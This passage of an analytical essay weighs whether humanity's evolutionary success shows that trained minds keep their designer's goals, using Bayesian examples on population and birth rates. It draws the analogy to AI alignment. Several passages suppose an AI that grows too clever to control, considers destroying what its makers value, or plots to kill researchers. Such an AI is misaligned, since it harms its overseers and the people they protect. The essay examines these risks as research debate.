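The comparison with donors is limited because every child has only one biological father. If all men tried to have 500 children, the average man would still have only as many as women were willing and able to bear. One man's shortfall of more than 99% therefore doesn't mean that humanity is 99% short of its potential. Byrnes allows for this in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), where he asks how close each person comes to the best they could do if everyone else carried on as before. This is a sensible test of an individual's motives, but individual shortfalls can't be added up across the species.

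Few men could find hundreds of willing recipients in any case, so a more modest comparison makes the critics' point better. Many couples in rich countries could raise another child with little risk that any of their children would go hungry. For a couple with two children, a third would increase their contribution to the next generation by half. When such couples stop at two because they want time, money or a career, their choice is direct evidence about their motives. World population is much less direct evidence, since it also depends on harvests and medicine.

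Cannell points out that individual failures are normal in any species, which is a good reason not to treat one childless person as a failure of natural selection. This reasoning is less convincing when many people across whole countries choose not to have children, because those choices all lower the birth rate and do not cancel out.

The two standards also have different implications for AI. The critic who guessed that humans would reach only about 1% of evolution's best possible score thought people might likewise get about 1% of what they want from a future shaped by AI. Cannell answered that Yudkowsky and MIRI usually warn about AI killing everyone, which is different from a future with 1% of the maximum possible value. He is right about the warnings. His low standard is the relevant one for the risk of extinction, and humans are an example of a system that has met it so far, but survival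 is too weak a test for the risk that people will lose most of what the future could offer.

### How far dominance should move an estimate

A small calculation shows how much the choice of hypotheses matters. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose someone starts with even odds between two possibilities:

- Human motives still track fitness, in which case the chance of humans becoming dominant is 0.9.
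- People are highly capable, but their motives have partly come apart from fitness, in which case the chance is 0.6.

After observing that humans are dominant, the probability that motives track fitness is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

So dominance moves the estimate only from 50% to 60%. Someone who started at 20% would end up at about 27%.

The crucial number is 0.6, the chance that capable people would become dominant anyway. A commenter on Grace's essay gave a reason to set it fairly high. Surviving and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so most capable creatures will pursue them whatever else they want. AI researchers call such aims *instrumentally convergent*. The commenter would be much more optimistic about AI if people only needed it to pursue one of these aims. But people want AI to care about human welfare, and that may not help an AI system achieve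 other goals.

This is a strong objection to Grace, who measures success by continued existence, but it applies less well to Cannell's count of gene copies. Money and safety help with nearly any goal, while raising a large family takes time and money away from most other goals. Capable people with other interests might well have protected themselves, taken over the land and stayed few in number. Someone who finds that likely would use a figure lower than 0.6.

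| Chance of dominance if motives have partly come apart | Probability that motives track fitness, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 53% |

Cannell's evidence is much stronger against a third possibility, that people would almost entirely stop having children as soon as they became intelligent enough to avoid it. Suppose the chance of dominance in that case is 0.01, and all three possibilities start out equally likely. Observing dominance then reduces the probability of the third from 33% to under 1%. The probability that motives track fitness rises to 60%, and the probability that they only partly track it to 40%.

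Dominance can therefore be excellent evidence that intelligence did not wreck human reproduction, but weak evidence that human motives remain closely tied to fitness. Part of the frustration in the exchange arises because Cannell is mostly arguing against the claim that intelligence wrecked reproduction, while his opponents mostly believe that human motives are no longer closely tied to fitness.

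### What caused the growth since 1850

People, livestock and pets now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes in total, of which about 900 million were added after 1850. The roughly 1.3 billion people alive in 1850 would have weighed about 65 million tonnes at 50 kg each. By this estimate, people account for a little over a third of the gain, and livestock and pets for the rest.

Our World in Data attributes the growth to energy and other resources that wild animals never had. People used fossil fuels and synthetic fertilizer, bred faster-growing, higher-yielding crops, and cleared land to keep livestock at higher densities than animals reach in the wild. None of this requires people to want children more than before. For example, a chemist who works on fertilizer for money or fame may end up feeding millions of other people's children.

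Genes for human motives can't have changed much since 1850, which was only about seven generations ago. Yet population growth rose from an average of about 1.4% per generation between the beginning of farming and 1850 to about 30% per generation since. Motives that stayed roughly the same cannot by themselves explain this acceleration. Technology and the culture that produced it are much better explanations.

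Motives still played some part in population growth, because people had to use the new resources in ways that kept children alive. Suppose women have five children each and three die before they can become parents. Two survive per couple, so the population is stable. If better food and medicine reduce deaths to one child in ten, 4.5 survive per couple and the population more than doubles in a generation. If women then choose to have 2.2 children, about two survive and growth stops, but the population is now much larger even though births per woman never rose.

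This is roughly what happened in many countries, although the real figures varied. Parents who wanted their children to live eagerly took up vaccines and clean water, as expected if a motive that served fitness in the past still serves it now. The wish for a large family was weaker, or gave way more easily to other wishes. Human motives therefore differ too much to be judged together. Parents' concern for the children they already have seems to have carried over to modern life much better than whatever led earlier people to have so many.

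Cannell could also object to measuring growth from 1850, because the population grew about 260-fold between the beginning of farming and 1850, and only about sixfold afterwards. That earlier growth supports his claim that humans' motives allowed them to cope with the change to farming. But it came before reliable contraception, so it is poor evidence of how many children people have when they can choose.

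Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to the UN's 2024 population projections. The UN expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

Birth rates belong in the calculation alongside dominance, because updating on population size alone uses only the evidence that favours Cannell. More than half of countries now have birth rates below the replacement level of 2.1 births per woman. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of this is 0.3 if motives track fitness and 0.8 if they have partly diverged from it. The estimated probability that motives track fitness then falls from 60% to 36%.

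### Whether people might abandon DNA

Some critics think humans' evolutionary success may not last. People might one day edit their children's genomes so heavily that few of the original gene variants remain, or copy their minds into computers and give up their bodies. Either change might seem fine to the people involved but would be terrible by a measure that counts existing human genes. One critic of Cannell's essay compared this to an AI that has become too clever to control and is considering actions that would destroy everything its makers value, as something it might reasonably do someday. Its makers would be alarmed even though nothing bad had happened yet.

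Cannell's reply is that these scenarios are speculation. Only the record so far counts as evidence, and it is one of success.

Another critic found this a strange idea of evidence, arguing that if researchers could inspect an AI's internal workings and found it plotting to kill them, they would have strong evidence of misalignment while they were still alive. Cannell agreed that such a plot would count, because the researchers would have observed it. He objected only to treating a forecast as an observation. The critic answered that people's plans are observable too, and that some transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biology, already say they would leave their bodies at the first opportunity.

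The critic has the stronger argument, because people's present attitudes can be evidence for a prediction, even though the prediction cannot be evidence for itself. It is less clear how strong that evidence is. Transhumanists are a small and unusual group. Another critic reported that nearly everyone whose views he knew wanted to transcend or end biological life, but he admitted that they might not be representative. Cannell added that opinions in 1900 were a poor guide to the world of 2023. People also often fail to do what they say they will do.

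Attitudes to having children may be more informative, since they are far more common. Most people would rather have a biological child than adopt, which suggests that they care about something close to passing on genes. But one critic who wants biological children would accept a treatment that made a child healthier and stronger by replacing a large share of the parents' gene variants. The critic suspects that most parents would too, as long as the child still resembled them and felt like their own. If so, parents care about family resemblance and a feeling of connection, which normally go together with shared genes but don't have to. This is still a guess, since nobody has offered parents the choice.

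A defender of the optimistic view doubts that everyone would give up biology even if the technology existed, because some people could not afford to copy their minds into a computer and others would refuse. Isolated peoples have kept living much as before despite industrialization, and some people might likewise keep living in biological bodies. Digital minds would also have little need for Earth-like planets. By Cannell's standard, a few million people living in biological bodies would still be a partial success, but his opponents could consider the same future an almost complete failure because most resources would go to beings without human genes.

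It is also unclear whether replacing DNA would count as a failure by evolution's standard. Byrnes illustrates this in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* with a story about Ev, a fictional demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted each person to do nearly the best they could for their own genes, so she gave them drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain. If people later replaced DNA with an artificial molecule that prevented cancer, Ev might be delighted or appalled, depending on whether she had cared about DNA in particular, but she would have designed the same early humans in either case.

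Byrnes thinks it is pointless to ask whether Ev would be pleased, because she is imaginary and a storyteller can give her any goal. He cares more about how surprised she would be. She gave people a taste for sweetness and a liking for novelty, and came back to find them drinking cola and exploring imaginary worlds in video games. Some had disliked parts of her design enough to change them with drugs that reduce appetite or prevent pregnancy. She would be just as surprised if she found eight million people instead of eight billion.

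The story is mainly about whether a designer can predict what a mind will want, which makes it closer to Hanson's reading of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares than to Soares's 2022 complaint. Ev had fewer tools than AI developers do. She left people alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can examine an AI system's internal workings and supervise it as it runs. Byrnes accepts that supervision could make a large difference, but he doubts that people could keep up with a system that kept making its own discoveries.
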